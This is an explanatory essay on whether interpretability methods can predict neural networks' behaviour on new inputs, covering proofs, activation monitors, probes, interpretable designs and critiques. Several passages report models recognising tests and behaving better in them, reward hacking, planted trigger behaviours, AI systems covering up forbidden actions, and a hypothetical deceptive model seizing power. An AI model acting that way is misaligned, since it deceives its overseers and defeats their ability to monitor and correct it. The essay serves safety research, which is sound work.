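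Other researchers prove narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents programs that find circuits in image models and prove that each circuit agrees with its model throughout a continuous region of inputs. The toy network's account has the same kind of guarantee between 0 and 1. For certified circuits, the guarantee instead covers changes to the dataset used to find them.

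A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. This is easy to write if the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless answer to a medical question. A guarantee for a chatbot would therefore have to cover a narrower property that researchers can define.

### Reading activations while the network runs

When nobody can prove how a network will behave, its operator can still check each input as it arrives. The simplest method is to record which units stay at zero on a large set of reference inputs and raise an alarm when a new input activates any of them. Suppose the reference inputs for the toy network all lie between 0 and 1, so that h3 is always zero. When (2, 2) arrives, h3 rises to 1.5 and the alarm goes off, without the operator having to know what h3 does.

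An alarm doesn't mean the answer has changed. At (1.3, 1.3), h3 is 0.1, which sets off the alarm, but the output is 2.2, so the answer is still "yes", as the account predicts. The operator could also watch for new combinations of familiar units, but this would cause many more false alarms. On (1, 0.5), for example, h1 and h2 fire together, which they never do on the four inputs in the original table, yet the account is exactly right. A large network has so many possible combinations that almost every input might count as new.

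In many current language models, units are rarely exactly zero, so an operator would have to choose a threshold for unusual activity. Another option is to train a probe to recognise a particular kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking while it is happening. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Such a probe learns from known examples, so an operator would still need evidence that it recognises new ways of cheating.

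These methods can warn about an input only after the network has processed at least part of it. The warning may still come early enough to stop an answer or an action, but a developer can't use it to find out before release how often the network will misbehave, or on which inputs.

Researchers can sometimes look for hidden behaviour earlier by comparing a fine-tuned model with the version it came from. Shone and Dunlap did this unit by unit in models that other researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as a response to a secret trigger. The changed units helped an auditor find the behaviour from the weights. This method requires access to the earlier version and works best when the behaviour comes from the fine-tuning.

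A check that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

### Networks built to be interpretable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for intrinsically interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her main point was that an explanation matching a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also argued that when the data consists of meaningful fields, as in many medical and criminal records, an interpretable model is often as accurate as a black box.

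Some interpretable models do let people predict the output for any input. One example in the survey by Gao and colleagues is the generalised additive model:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Each function fᵢ depends on a single input feature, so a person can plot it as a curve. To predict the output for a new input, they read one value from each curve and add the values up. This works even if nobody has seen that combination of features. If the pneumonia model Lipton described had this form, a doctor could see that asthma lowers the predicted risk before using the model on any patient. The toy network can't take this form, because the effect of x1 on the output depends on x2.

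Additive models are too simple for most language tasks, and more powerful designs give up some of this transparency. A strict concept bottleneck model can lose information that its list of concepts doesn't cover. Gao and colleagues explain that hybrid versions avoid this by adding a second channel that carries other information to the output. The second channel makes them more accurate, but part of the answer no longer comes from the named concepts.

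Another approach is to train models whose units have only a few connections each. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI did this by training small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. The circuits for simple tasks were small enough for a person to follow. But sparser models of the same size were less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger models interpretable. They found each circuit by testing which parts of the model a chosen task needed, so a circuit might leave out a part that matters only on other inputs.

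### A language model with 33,000 concepts

The most ambitious recent attempt is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its developers compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of text. They then placed a concept module between the transformer and the final layer that chooses tokens. The score of each possible token is exactly

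score = (sum of the contributions of known concepts) + (contribution of everything else)

People can therefore see how much each concept contributed to an output, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In a series of smaller models, the penalty for adding concepts didn't grow with scale, and larger models relied more on the known concepts and less on the remainder.

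This is strong evidence that an interpretable language model need not be weak. But the formula applies only after the transformer has computed which concepts are present, and the transformer is still a large network that nobody can follow by hand. To predict the output for a new prompt, a person would need to know which concepts the prompt will activate.

The toy network's output is also an exact sum, 2·h1 − h2 − 10·h3. An analyst with this formula knows that h3 could have a large effect and is worth investigating, which is an advantage over the account inferred from the table. But the analyst can't tell from the formula alone that h3 fires when the inputs add up to more than 2.5. Designs like Steerling-8B therefore narrow the problem of predicting new behaviour, whereas a simple additive model removes it.

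### Why laboratories changed their aims

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team said it would instead work directly on problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on *proxy tasks*, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real goal.

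The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 making dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate a dictionary had to be to be useful. They learned far more by testing the prediction that probes built on dictionary features would perform better on new data, even though it was mostly wrong. They also judged that nearly complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, but that a very incomplete understanding had already been useful.

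Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda noted that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

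In this example, the developers wanted to know how the model would behave in real use, on inputs nobody had tried, but the model could distinguish their tests from real use. Changing its activations gave them an estimate that ordinary tests couldn't. The estimate was uncertain because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests and may have changed other things as well.

Some critics think this approach gives up too much. One commenter on the post argued that it is nearly impossible to justify the most important scientific breakthroughs in advance by their practical benefits, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work that way. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge their tools against simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives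 will be whatever performs best on those tasks, whether or not it leads to understanding.

That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to predict new behaviour, since a tool can do well on a familiar task without showing where it will fail. But proxy tasks can include unfamiliar inputs, and a test of that kind exposed the weakness of DeepMind's sparse probes. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda doesn't see a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

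Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey explained on 3 December 2026. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

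Investigators also need to know what led AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations explain past behaviour, while monitoring catches problems as they occur. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will affect a model's later behaviour, the only one of these aims that requires a forecast.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

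Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers are studying networks at the wrong level. They think a large network is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, they suggest, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

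Their most important argument for prediction is that a short explanation leaves out edge cases, where the risks often are. Compact proofs provide some evidence for this. As Gross and colleagues shortened their proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell from over 95% to about 70%, although the models were right almost every time. But the results also count against the stronger claim that compression is hopeless, because the cubic proof left out a lot of detail and lost less than five percentage points.

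Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that over a decade of research has produced almost no returns. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers took months to find a group of units involved in one task, and these units worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting instead with patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can use to detect or change properties such as honesty.

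Part of this record looks better now. Gurnee and colleagues have since used a mechanism to design an input that misled a language model, and Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that individual units mix several features. The proposed alternative, patterns across many units, has to pass the same test as circuits. Researchers find these patterns using some examples and must check whether they hold on others. Sometimes they do, as with the linear probe that still recognised harmful requests under new jailbreaks. One reader of the essay questioned the sharp division between the two approaches and reported that groups of dictionary features that fire together had affected a model's predictions several times as much as the best single feature.

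### Explaining only after the fact

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability researchers explain phenomena that someone else has already found by watching behaviour. One example is *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training data. Researchers saw this happen before they examined the networks. Another example is induction heads, which help a model copy earlier text. Segerie argues that researchers discovered the sudden improvement in copying by measuring the model's performance, and that looking inside only showed that the heads appeared at the same time.

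Segerie asked whether there were any counterexamples, and there are now a few, such as the forecasts Li and colleagues made from attention heads and Gurnee and colleagues' prediction about "@@". But these concerned narrow tasks in existing models. Segerie was asking mainly about dangerous behaviour and the abilities of future systems, and the criticism still largely holds for those.

The essay also quotes an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger about models that might deceive their overseers. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for one, just as a factory cleaning robot needs no plan for finding itself in a jungle. The model might still seize power if the opportunity arose. An analyst who could read all of such a model's current thoughts perfectly would find no plan, because the model would form one only when the new input arrived.
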